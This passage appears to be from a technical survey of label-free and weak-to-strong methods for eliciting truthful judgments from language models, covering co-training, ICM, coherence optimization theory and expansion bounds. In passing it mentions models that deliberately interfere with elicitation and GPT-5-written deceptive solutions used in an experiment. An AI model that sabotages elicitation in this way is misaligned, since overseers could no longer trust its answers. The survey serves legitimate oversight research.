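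$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(X)=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2.$$

This measure approaches 100% if the political scores all lie near the average math score, and is 50% if both sets of scores have the same distribution. Every label-free and easy-to-hard method had a result below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math problems. When the political and math scores have the same average, a result below 60% means the political scores vary at least 82% as widely as the math scores.

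The methods failed for different reasons. Some label-free probes learned to separate math from politics, a distinction unrelated to correctness, like the clusters for algebra and geometry. Bootstrapping classified the math answers well but marked all the liberal answers as correct. Keeping only a method's most confident classifications therefore wouldn't reliably exclude questions the model can't answer.

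The hybrid probes and ensembles helped in only some tests. For example, ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political-leaning feature but not the toxicity feature. Combining many probes is useful only if some of them detect the right feature and the weighting favors those probes. If many probes detect a salient wrong feature, an ensemble that follows the majority may give that feature even more weight.

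Canavan and colleagues' tests didn't include fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Current models are far more capable and would probably do better on the tasks themselves. But the tests were generous in some respects. The researchers used true labels to orient the label-free probes, chose the layer by how well CCS worked on the unmodified math problems, and didn't consider models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

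Canavan and colleagues warn that failures could go unnoticed in practice. If a company used a label-free method to detect illegal actions by AI systems that people can't recognize as illegal, it would have no test set to check whether the method had found another feature instead. Good results on ordinary benchmarks wouldn't rule this out.

Comparing several methods can reveal some failures without labels. If two classifiers disagree on 30% of solutions, at least one is wrong on 15% or more. Agreement is weaker evidence of success, because several methods can pick up the same salient feature instead of the truth, as apparently happened with the professor's opinion.

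## Coherence across questions as a source of labels

A contrast pair ties an answer only to its own negation, so a method can reverse its answer to one question without affecting the rest. We get stronger constraints if we require separate sources of evidence to agree about the same question, or require answers to different questions to be consistent with each other.

### Two views of one example

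*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) classifies university web pages, for example by whether a page belongs to a faculty member. It uses two views of each page, the words on the page and the words in links that point to it, and assumes that either view alone is enough to determine the label. A pair of classifiers, one for each view, is compatible with the unlabeled data if the two never disagree about a page.

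In co-training, each classifier supplies labels for the other. A link with the text "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty page, so that page becomes a likely positive example for the classifier that uses page text. That classifier may learn that faculty pages often contain the phrase "research interests", and can then label more pages for the classifier that uses link text.

This works best if the two views are conditionally independent given the label, meaning that once we know the label, one view gives no further information about the other. Suppose a rule based on links correctly labels 80% of the pages in each class. Among pages with the same true label, its mistakes are then unrelated to the words on the page. A classifier trained on those words can become more accurate than the rule that labeled its data, because the mistakes act as random noise and average out over enough pages.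 Blum and Mitchell showed that under this condition, unlabeled data alone can raise a weak predictor's accuracy as high as desired, provided the task can be learned from labels with random errors.

We can see why by drawing a line between a page text and a link text whenever the two can occur together. Compatible classifiers must give the same label to two texts joined by a line. If the views are independent given the label, any faculty page text can occur with any faculty link text, so the lines connect all the faculty texts into one group and all the other texts into another. Only four compatible labelings remain: the right one, its reverse, and two that give every page the same label. One trusted example of each kind is enough to choose among them. For the 722 manuscripts, by contrast, negation consistency left all $2^{722}$ labelings possible.

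Conditional independence is plausible when the label produces each view separately, as in some anticausal tasks. Blum and Mitchell considered it somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people write a page and the links to it, but noted that such a powerful consequence is a reason to doubt the assumption. It would be harder to defend for long solutions. A proof's text and numerical checks of its claims both reveal the proof's subject, so they are not independent given correctness. Two classifiers that separate algebra from geometry would also agree on every solution.

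### Three judges and no answer key

Agreement can also reveal how accurate each source is. Suppose three judges mark the same solutions as correct or incorrect. Each is right 80% of the time, whether or not the solution is correct, and their errors are independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of solutions. A researcher can measure this rate without knowing which solutions are correct.

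To work backwards, let $a_i$ be the accuracy of judge $i$ and $A_{ij}$ the rate at which judges $i$ and $j$ agree. Then

$$2A_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

With two judges, an agreement rate of 68% could mean that both are right 80% of the time, or that one is always right and the other is right 68% of the time. A third judge provides enough equations to solve for each accuracy:

$$(2a_1-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}=\frac{0.36\times0.36}{0.36}=0.36.$$

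Judge 1 is therefore right either 80% or 20% of the time. If we assume the judges do better than chance, its accuracy is 80%.

Now suppose that judges 1 and 2 misjudge the same 10% of solutions because both miss a subtle kind of error. All other mistakes are independent, and each judge is still right 80% of the time overall. Judges 1 and 2 now agree with each other on 82% of solutions, and each agrees with judge 3 on 68%. Because of the shared mistakes, the formula overestimates the accuracy of judges 1 and 2 at 90% and underestimates that of judge 3 at 72%.

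Adding a fourth independent judge would reveal the problem. If all errors are independent, $(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{34}-1)$ equals $(2A_{13}-1)(2A_{24}-1)$, but here the two products are 0.23 and 0.13. But if all four judges get the same 10% of solutions wrong, the products are equal and the formula gives each judge an accuracy of 90%. Language models trained on much the same text could easily share such mistakes.

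### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen and colleagues compare a single model's answers to many questions, rather than comparing judges. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another. If a set of solutions is labeled by correctness rather than at random, the labels follow a pattern, and a model given most of them may detect it and predict the rest.

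ICM gives each set of labels $D$ the score

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labeled examples})-I(D).$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. To calculate each term, the researcher puts all the other labeled examples into the model's prompt and records the probability it assigns to the remaining example's label. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same math problem that are both labeled "true". Counting contradictions matters because labels are also easy to predict when they are all the same. The weight $\alpha$ is usually between 20 and 50.

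Trying every possible labeling of a thousand examples is infeasible, so ICM builds one step by step:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways to label the two examples involved, and choose the one with the highest score.
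4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
5. Lower the temperature $T$ and repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Step 4 lets the search recover from poor early choices. With the standard settings, ICM has about an 82% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 2 at the first iteration, and about a 21% chance at the thousandth. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, final accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

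Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels that ICM had produced. They tested the models on solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), answers to questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness (Alpaca). They also tried a task that people find hard, which was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows accuracy in percent:

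| Task | Benchmark or human labels | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 | – |

For Alpaca, the first column used one person's judgment per example, while the test labels were majority votes of four people. On the gender task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so ICM elicited an ability that training on their labels could not have reliably produced.

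When Wen and colleagues randomly flipped enough correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, the results were worse than with ICM's labels, so tolerance of noisy labels alone doesn't explain how well ICM works. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. This helps when that understanding is sound, but when it isn't, the mistakes will follow a pattern, which makes them harder to notice than random errors.

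ICM also worked for a larger model. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then trained Claude 4 Sonnet on them as a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. On average, an assistant trained with this reward model matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on math and coding. On two difficult test sets, most reward models scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so it evidently learned something from those labels that ICM could not elicit.

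ICM was also the method that failed on the preference for poems about the sun, which wasn't salient to the model. A model could probably predict such labels given enough examples, so they would be coherent too. Coherence alone gave ICM no basis for choosing them over labels based on a more familiar idea of quality.

### How much simpler methods achieve

Much of ICM's success may have little to do with maximizing coherence. In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same tasks. First, they added a few randomly labeled examples to the prompt, which alone closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a prompt with no examples and one with many correctly labeled examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example came within a percentage point of using correct labels. The examples probably helped by showing the model the kind of task and the expected form of the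 answer.

Random labels weren't enough for GSM8K, where they reached about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels. Bootstrapping, which reuses the model's own earlier answers as examples, closed most of the remaining gap. Two rounds of bootstrapping plus a logical consistency check recovered 83% to 100% of the gap in prompting and 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap in fine-tuning. None of these methods explicitly maximized mutual predictability, though bootstrapping may increase it indirectly.

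Training on self-generated labels matched training on correct labels only when the training sets were small, at about 2,000 examples. With about 30,000 examples, models trained on correct labels improved by roughly ten percentage points. Those trained on self-generated labels mostly did not change, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger training runs taught the models something new, which elicitation cannot do.

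They also found a flaw in the TruthfulQA test. Both teams grouped the answers to each question by their true labels, and the consistency check required all answers in a group to share a label. For example, when a question asked for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, the suggested answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg had to be labeled all true or all false. If the model recognized that one was wrong, it also had to label the others correctly. The 90.9% in the table therefore comes from a method that used some label information.

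Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 examples. Without correct labels, a researcher wouldn't know to stop at the peak. In a separate comparison, a probe inspired by mutual predictability did about as well as CCS. They explain that both methods look for a wide gap between two groups of activations, which is a form of low-density separation.

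### Coherence as joint probability

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They consider a complete set of answers $\pi$, with one answer $\pi_n$ to each question $n$, and define its coherence as

$$\chi(\pi)=\log_2 P(\pi_1)+\log_2 P(\pi_2\mid\pi_1)+\log_2 P(\pi_3\mid\pi_1,\pi_2)+\cdots$$

This is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all the answers together. Its negative, $-\chi(\pi)$, is the length in bits of the shortest description of the answers in a code based on the model's probabilities, so coherent answers are those the model can compress well.

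In one of their examples, 30% of people use mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and four other combinations of sauces each account for 17.5%. For burgers alone, 35% use mustard, more than use mayonnaise. A model that answers each question separately will therefore avoid mayonnaise, although mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination. That combination has a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the others.

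Searching all combinations is impractical when there are many questions, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. If the probabilities are consistent with one another, and changing one answer at a time can lead from any combination to any other, the process eventually visits each combination with probability proportional to $2^{\beta\chi(\pi)}$. The second condition fails in the sauce example, because using mayonnaise on only one of the two foods has zero probability, so the process could never switch to or from mayonnaise on both. If such mixtures were very rare instead of impossible, the process would eventually choose mayonnaise on both about 30% of the time when $\beta=1$ and 98% of the time when $\beta=10$. Debate between two copies of a model also fits this scheme, with each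 side revising its argument in response to the other's.

ICM's objective is slightly different because the model predicts each answer from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. Suppose two solutions depend on the same lemma, so they are either both correct or both wrong, and the model assigns a 90% probability to the lemma being true. Each label then determines the other, so "both correct" and "both wrong" have the same perfect mutual predictability. Their coherence is −0.15 and −3.32 respectively, so only coherence reflects the probability that the lemma is true.

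### What the theorems guarantee

Coherence limits how far a set of answers can do better on questions with trusted labels than on the rest. Let $\alpha(\pi)$ be the share of all answers that are correct, and $\alpha_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ the share correct on $N$ randomly chosen questions with trusted labels. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every possible set of answers satisfies

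$$|\alpha_{\text{train}}(\pi)-\alpha(\pi)|\le\sqrt{\frac{\log_2(e/\delta)-2\chi(\pi)}{2N}}.$$

Coherent answers can still be false under the bound. If a highly coherent set of answers fails on the trusted questions, the bound implies that it is mostly wrong on the other questions too.

The bound also requires very high coherence. Suppose a model can predict each label for the 722 manuscripts from the earlier ones with 93% probability. Describing the labels then takes about 0.1 bits each, or 72 bits in total. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the gap is at most ten percentage points, we would need about 7,500 trusted labels, which is about ten times the number of manuscripts. A standard bound with smaller constants would still require about 2,700. For the bound to be this tight with fewer trusted labels than questions, the model would have to predict almost every label with more than 99%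 probability.

The theory's main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns which model should supply the probabilities. A learner chooses the answers that maximize accuracy on the trusted labels minus a penalty for description length. Let $P$ be the prior, meaning the distribution that determines this length, and suppose that the correct answers follow a distribution $Q$. The expected length of the correct answers is

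$$-\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim Q}[\log_2 P(\pi)]=H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ doesn't depend on the prior. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits from using $P$ in place of $Q$. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore highest for the available prior with the smallest divergence. Qiu and colleagues argue that this prior is a pretrained model, because it has learned from the largest sample of relevant data.

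The theorem applies only when $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is much larger than the expected description length. If that length is 72 bits, $\delta$ has to be far below $2^{-72}$, so the guarantee is about failures much rarer than one in $10^{21}$. Qiu and colleagues also caution that the theorem maximizes a lower bound on accuracy, which may be far from the accuracy a method achieves. Subtracting any positive penalty from a valid lower bound gives another valid bound, and anyone could call the method that maximizes it optimal. Even a tight worst-case bound wouldn't prove that coherence works best on typical problems, and they haven't compared it with other ways of penalizing complexity.

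The argument for pretrained models has another weak point. The theorem favors the prior closest to the distribution of correct answers, but pretraining brings a model closer to the distribution of text. The two differ wherever people commonly write false things.

### Coherence without an accuracy term

In practice, label-free methods maximize coherence alone, without the accuracy term in Theorem 5.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a trained model has already absorbed the missing labels. Let $B$ be the labeled data it learned from and $A$ a set of new answers. By the rules of probability,

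$$\log P(A\mid B)+\log P(B)=\log P(A)+\log P(B\mid A).$$

Since $\log P(B)$ is fixed, new answers that are coherent given the old labels also maximize the right-hand side. These answers are therefore coherent in themselves and would have helped predict the old labels.

This identity is exact for consistent probabilities, but Qiu and colleagues need a stronger claim to replace the accuracy term. In Conjecture 5.9, they propose that maximizing coherence alone is asymptotically equivalent to the full method if the number of new questions is roughly comparable to the number of relevant labeled examples the model has learned from. Their supporting argument relies on two approximations they haven't proved, and Theorem 5.5 doesn't depend on this argument.

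Qiu and colleagues warn that, under the conjecture, accuracy can suffer without limit when new questions come from an area that the labeled data barely covers. This is a problem for tasks beyond human ability, such as research-level proofs, where a model may have seen few comparable examples with reliable verdicts. Even a modest number of new questions could then be too many.

The main experiment tested coherence optimization on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. In each run, the model gave its own numerical answers to 100 GSM8K questions instead of judging given solutions. In each of 40 rounds, a random quarter of its current answers went into the prompt, and the model answered the other questions again. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 separate questions, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

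Accuracy had usually been higher earlier in the run. Each run's best round came around the twentieth, and accuracy in those best rounds averaged 45.9%. Some of this difference is chance, because picking the best of many fluctuating scores overstates accuracy. But Qiu and colleagues also report signs of over-optimization. When they used only the current answers as examples, some runs collapsed into a narrow set of responses. To reduce this, they drew half of the new answers from the original prompt. They also recommend stopping early or lowering $\beta$, but finding the right setting requires a way to measure accuracy.

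Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows that coherence can improve at the expense of other qualities. They ran 2,048 rounds with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, and chose the setup where this effect was clearest. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The shared style made the answers easier to predict from one another, whether or not they were true.

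### Agreement between rewordings

A second theory uses a narrower definition of coherence. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it gives the same answer probabilities to a question and to any rewording that preserves the task. Their method projects the original model $\pi_0$ onto the set of coherent models, replacing it with the closest one, $\hat\pi$. They measure closeness with a Bregman divergence $B$, a type of distance that includes squared distance.

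If the ideal model $\pi^*$ is itself coherent and belongs to the permitted class of models, then

$$B(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\le B(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)-B(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The new model is closer to the ideal by at least the amount it moved. Suppose a model assigns a solution a 90% chance of being correct with one wording of the question and a 20% chance with another, and both wordings are equally common. With squared distance, the closest coherent model assigns 55% both times. The average squared error falls from 0.325 to 0.2025 if the solution is correct, and from 0.425 to 0.3025 if it is incorrect. The improvement is 0.1225 in both cases, so we can be sure of it without knowing the answer.

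But a smaller squared error doesn't guarantee more correct verdicts. If the solution is incorrect, the original model reached the right verdict with one of the two wordings, while the projected model reaches the wrong verdict with both.

The guarantee also depends on choosing rewordings that preserve the answer. If the ideal model is only approximately coherent, Mohri and colleagues guarantee an improvement when its divergence from the nearest permitted coherent model is small enough. For squared distance, that means less than a quarter of the divergence between the original model and its projection, or about 0.03 in the example.

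The result can depend on which divergence we use, so a cautious researcher might consider a family of divergences and choose the coherent model whose largest divergence from the original model is smallest. Mohri and colleagues show that this minimax choice can make a model worse. In their counterexample, the original model gives answer 1 to one wording and answer 2 to the other, while the ideal model gives answer 2 to both. The minimax solution splits its probability evenly between the two answers. One divergence in the family gives a weight of $M$ to the probability of answer 2 under the second wording, where the original model was exactly right. That divergence from the ideal model changes from 1 to $(3+M)/8$, which is an increase whenever $M$ exceeds 5.

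Even the ordinary projection corrects only mistakes that vary with the wording. If a model repeats a misconception however we phrase the question, it is already coherent in this sense, and the projection leaves it unchanged. Qiu and colleagues' definition also requires an answer to fit the answers to other questions, so a misconception that conflicts with many facts could have low coherence even if the model states it consistently.

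### Coherent sets of false beliefs

A false theory can be as orderly as a true one. If every proof in a collection relies on the same false lemma, a model can compress the verdicts by assuming that the lemma is true. In Krestnikov's experiments, small models favored correct solutions over random errors but often lost that preference when the errors followed a consistent rule. The beliefs a referee would hold also form an orderly pattern, and models have read a lot of text by people with similar beliefs.

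Qiu and colleagues reply that coherence optimization starts from the probabilities of a pretrained model, which has learned many facts that a false theory would contradict. Most coherent but false sets of answers should therefore be improbable from the start. On this view, the supervision comes from the pretraining data, and the method is label-free only in that nobody adds more labels. They also expect models with stronger reasoning to find subtler contradictions.

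An experiment by Qiu and colleagues offers some support for this. They asked GPT-5 to write honest solutions to difficult applied math problems, and deceptive ones that were wrong but convincing. A judge model with only 0.6 billion parameters assigned higher probabilities to the deceptive solutions when it considered them one at a time. To test how well the solutions fit together, they then measured how much more probable each group of about five related solutions was together than separately, and the honest groups scored higher. It remains unclear whether the method would detect mistakes that arise naturally, or that a model has learned to hide. A mistaken lemma that a whole field accepts, for example, might not cause any mismatch between solutions.

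Qiu and colleagues also point out that false ideologies, such as the moral defense of slavery, have usually failed because they conflicted with new observations. But a model that only rearranges its own answers receives no new observations. Shrivastava and colleagues are more cautious about very capable models, and warn that these methods may fail where false human beliefs are consistent and salient. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, a professor's opinion misled most methods, which gives some support to this concern.

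The reply depends on how probable the truth is under the pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues require the true set of answers to have a shorter description than the average set drawn from the model. Otherwise, they say, the guarantee is empty and the method may choose answers that are coherent but false. But this condition doesn't ensure that the most coherent answers are true. Suppose a false theory's answers take 20 bits to describe, the true answers take 30, and an average set takes 60. The true answers are far more probable than an average set, but a method that maximizes coherence will choose the false theory's answers.

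A few trusted labels could reverse that choice. A difference of 10 bits gives the false theory odds of about 1,000 to 1. If labels are right 95% of the time, each label that matches the true theory on a question where the theories give different answers shifts the odds toward it by a factor of 19, so three such labels are enough. But if the model favors the false theory by an average of 0.1 bits per question, the difference grows to 100 bits over 1,000 unlabeled questions, and reversing the choice takes 24 such labels. More unlabeled data then makes the mistake harder to correct, and the correcting labels have to come from someone who doesn't share the false belief.

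## Weak labels and the expansion condition

Trusted labels for long solutions are scarce, but weak labels are easy to get. Non-experts can give quick verdicts, simple rules can flag suspicious steps, and a small model can grade a million solutions. When developers train a stronger model on these labels, it often becomes more accurate than the source of the labels, even though the labels include mistakes. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. The source of the labels is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student.

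### Students that outperform their teachers

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this effect with models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on true labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. A second copy of the larger model, fine-tuned on true labels, showed the best result they could hope for. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

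$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the copy trained on true labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident predictions |
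| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some closer pairs | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modeling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Fine-tuning first on the task's text without labels |

The poor result on reward modeling matters because this task is closest to how developers train assistants.

Adding a confidence loss helped on language tasks. This extra training term, closely related to Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimization, rewards the student for confident predictions even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, but for smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several ways to improve weak-to-strong training, and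 only a version of the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

Students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires true labels. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against true labels many times during development, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

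*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints from two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their teachers, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining continued. This ability correlated strongly with how well the models represented concepts as directions in their activations. This fits the view that weak labels help a student locate a concept it has already learned.

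### A teacher's errors are not random noise

The teacher's mistakes here are not independent, so averaging them out doesn't explain why a student might outperform its teacher. If each label had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the student could average out the mistakes, as in co-training.

If a teacher model always returns the same label for the same solution, its probability of error on that solution is either 0 or 1. A sufficiently flexible student with unlimited data would learn to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, and so recover none of the gap.

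Standard theory for weak labels gives poor guarantees. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) shows this by applying an earlier theorem by Fu and colleagues to a simple two-label example. If the teacher labels every input and is wrong on a fraction $\alpha$ of them, the theorem implies that the student's error is at most $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$. For a teacher with 20% error, the bound is 64%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from random guessing.

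The bound is loose because it doesn't depend on the kind of student model that learns from the labels. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with a crude rule for movie reviews. The rule labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs in it more often than "horrible", negative if less often, and otherwise gives no label. It labels only 6% of reviews. They trained two linear classifiers on these labels. One used word counts, relied on the same two words, and reached an accuracy of 50.1%. The other used vectors from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that places texts with similar meanings near each other. Its accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 89.4% when they trained it on true labels.

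The second student improved in two ways. It corrected some of the teacher's mistakes on covered negative reviews, an effect called pseudolabel correction. It also classified many reviews that the teacher had left unlabeled, which is called coverage expansion.

### Neighbors, robustness and expansion

To explain both effects, Lang and colleagues start with a neighborhood $\mathcal N(x)$, a set of inputs related to $x$, such as paraphrases of a text or activations within a certain distance. The relation must be symmetric, so if one input is a neighbor of another, the second is also a neighbor of the first.

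A student is robust at $x$ if it gives $x$ and all its neighbors the same label. Real classifiers rarely meet this standard everywhere, so the theory also covers average-case robustness, which requires only that a student usually agrees with itself on a random input and a random neighbor:

$$\Pr[f(x)\ne f(x')]\le\gamma.$$

The student is $\eta$-robust at $x$ if it changes its answer on at most a fraction $\eta$ of the neighbors of $x$, weighted by how common they are. It can fail to be $\eta$-robust on at most a fraction $\gamma/\eta$ of inputs. For example, if the student disagrees with itself on 0.5% of random pairs, it can change its answer on more than 25% of neighbors for at most 2% of inputs.

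Expansion describes how neighborhoods connect two sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$. The pair has $(c,q)$-expansion if, for every subset $U$ of $B$,

$$\Pr(U\mid B)>q\quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr(\mathcal N(U)\mid A)>c\,\Pr(U\mid B).$$

With $c=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, any subset that makes up half of $B$ must have neighbors that make up more than 45% of $A$. The theorems require this only of subsets where some available student is robust and right, or robust and wrong.

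Now consider solutions with the same true label. Let $G$ be the ones the teacher labels correctly and $B$ the ones it mislabels, with $B$ making up a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. If $G$ expands into $B$, a robust student can't copy all the mistakes without also getting many solutions in $G$ wrong:

1. Suppose the student is right on a fraction $u$ of $G$, with $u>q$. By expansion, the neighbors of these solutions make up more than a fraction $cu$ of $B$.
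2. The student is robust, so it gives those neighbors the same label.
3. All the solutions have the same true label, so the student is right on more than a fraction $cu$ of $B$, where the teacher is wrong.
4. A student that copies every mistake is right on none of $B$. This is possible only if $u$ is at most $q$, so the student must be wrong on almost all of $G$.

Suppose $\alpha=0.2$ and $q=0.1$. A robust student that copies every mistake must disagree with the teacher on at least 90% of $G$, which is 72% of all these solutions. A student that gets everything right disagrees with the teacher on only 20%. Training a robust student to match the teacher therefore favors getting everything right over copying every mistake.

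If the student is robust only on average, the neighborhood must stay large even when we ignore a fraction $\eta$ of the links, weighted by probability. Otherwise, the student could change its answer across exactly the few links that connect $G$ to $B$.

### The bounds for correction and coverage

Let $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y)$ be the rate at which student $f$ disagrees with the teacher and $\mathrm{err}(f,y)$ its rate of real mistakes, both among covered inputs with one true label. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of these inputs where the student isn't robust. Lang and colleagues prove that

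$$\mathrm{err}(f,y)\le \mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y)+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac32c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\rho.$$

This requires expansion from $G$ into $B$ with $q<\tfrac34(1-2\alpha)$. The student must also contradict the teacher or fail to be robust on no more than a fraction $(1-\alpha+3c\alpha)/4$ of inputs. For $\alpha=0.2$ and $c=0.9$, the limits are 0.45 for $q$ and 33.5% of inputs for the student.

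Their more precise version uses $c'=c/(1-\alpha+c\alpha)$:

$$\mathrm{err}(f,y)\le\frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y)-\alpha(2c'-1)+2c'\alpha\rho}{1-2c'\alpha}.$$

It applies if the student contradicts the teacher or isn't robust on at most a fraction $1-q-\alpha$ of inputs.

The argument for uncovered inputs uses two kinds of expansion. Let $m$ be the student's error rate on them, and suppose it is robust. Where it is wrong, it is also wrong on neighbors in $G$, so it contradicts the teacher's correct labels there. Where it is right, it is also right on neighbors in $B$, so it contradicts the teacher's wrong labels. If uncovered inputs expand into both sets by a factor $c$, the total disagreement is at least

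$$c\,[m(1-\alpha)+(1-m)\alpha].$$

If the student agrees with the teacher more than a large $m$ would allow, $m$ must be small. With $\rho_T$ for the fraction of uncovered inputs where the student isn't robust, the full bound is

$$m\le\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)\rho_T+\max\left\{q,\;\frac{\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y)-c\alpha}{c(1-2\alpha)}\right\},$$

provided that $\mathrm{err}(f,\tilde y)+\rho_T<c(1-q-\alpha)$.

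The next table applies these bounds to a teacher with 20% error. The student disagrees with the teacher on 20% of covered inputs and is robust everywhere, and $q$ is small enough to ignore.

| Expansion $c$ | Covered inputs, simple bound | Covered inputs, precise bound | Uncovered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 22.9% | 33.3% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

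The precise bound guarantees that the student improves on the teacher only when $c$ exceeds about 0.57. The last row corresponds to co-training with views that are independent given the label. If the student isn't robust on 2% of covered inputs, the precise bound for $c=0.9$ rises from 5.2% to 6.3%.

A researcher can measure how often the student agrees with the teacher, and can estimate the student's robustness by generating neighbors. But $\alpha$ and $c$ depend on which of the teacher's labels are wrong, so the researcher can't determine them from unlabeled data alone.

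### An earlier theorem on self-training

Wei, Shen and colleagues had already used expansion in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) to explain self-training, where a model learns from pseudolabels produced by an earlier model. They assume that, within each class, any set containing at most a fraction $a$ of the inputs has a neighborhood that is at least $c$ times as large or fills the class. They apply this assumption to the mislabeled inputs. The neighborhood includes the set itself, so with $c=5$, the mislabeled inputs have at least four times as many correctly labeled neighbors.

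Let $\bar a$ be the teacher's highest error rate in any class. The theorem requires $\bar a$ to be below 1/3 and the expansion factor to be above 3, and it counts any factor above $1/\bar a$ as $1/\bar a$. If $\mu$ bounds the fraction of inputs for which a permitted change can alter the true label, the student's error is at most

$$\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{err}(\text{teacher})+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

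For a teacher with 20% error in every class, $c$ can be at most 5, so the error bound is at best 10% plus $2.5\mu$. With $c=4$, the bound is 13.3% plus $2.7\mu$.

The theorem applies to a student that minimizes a weighted combination of disagreement with the teacher and inconsistency between neighbors. The right weights depend on $c$, so a researcher would have to know $c$ in advance. Lang and colleagues instead give a bound for any student that meets their conditions. They also allow the teacher to leave most inputs unlabeled, whereas the earlier theorem requires the teacher to label at least two thirds of them if we count missing labels as mistakes.

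Wei and colleagues also address a problem that cluster-based methods have in high dimensions. Two sampled activations in thousands of dimensions are almost never close enough to be neighbors, but expansion has to hold only for the full distribution, and a neural network can generalize from the sample to the inputs in between. If a network can separate the classes by a wide margin, the number of unlabeled examples their guarantee requires grows polynomially with the dimension, while earlier cluster methods needed exponentially many.

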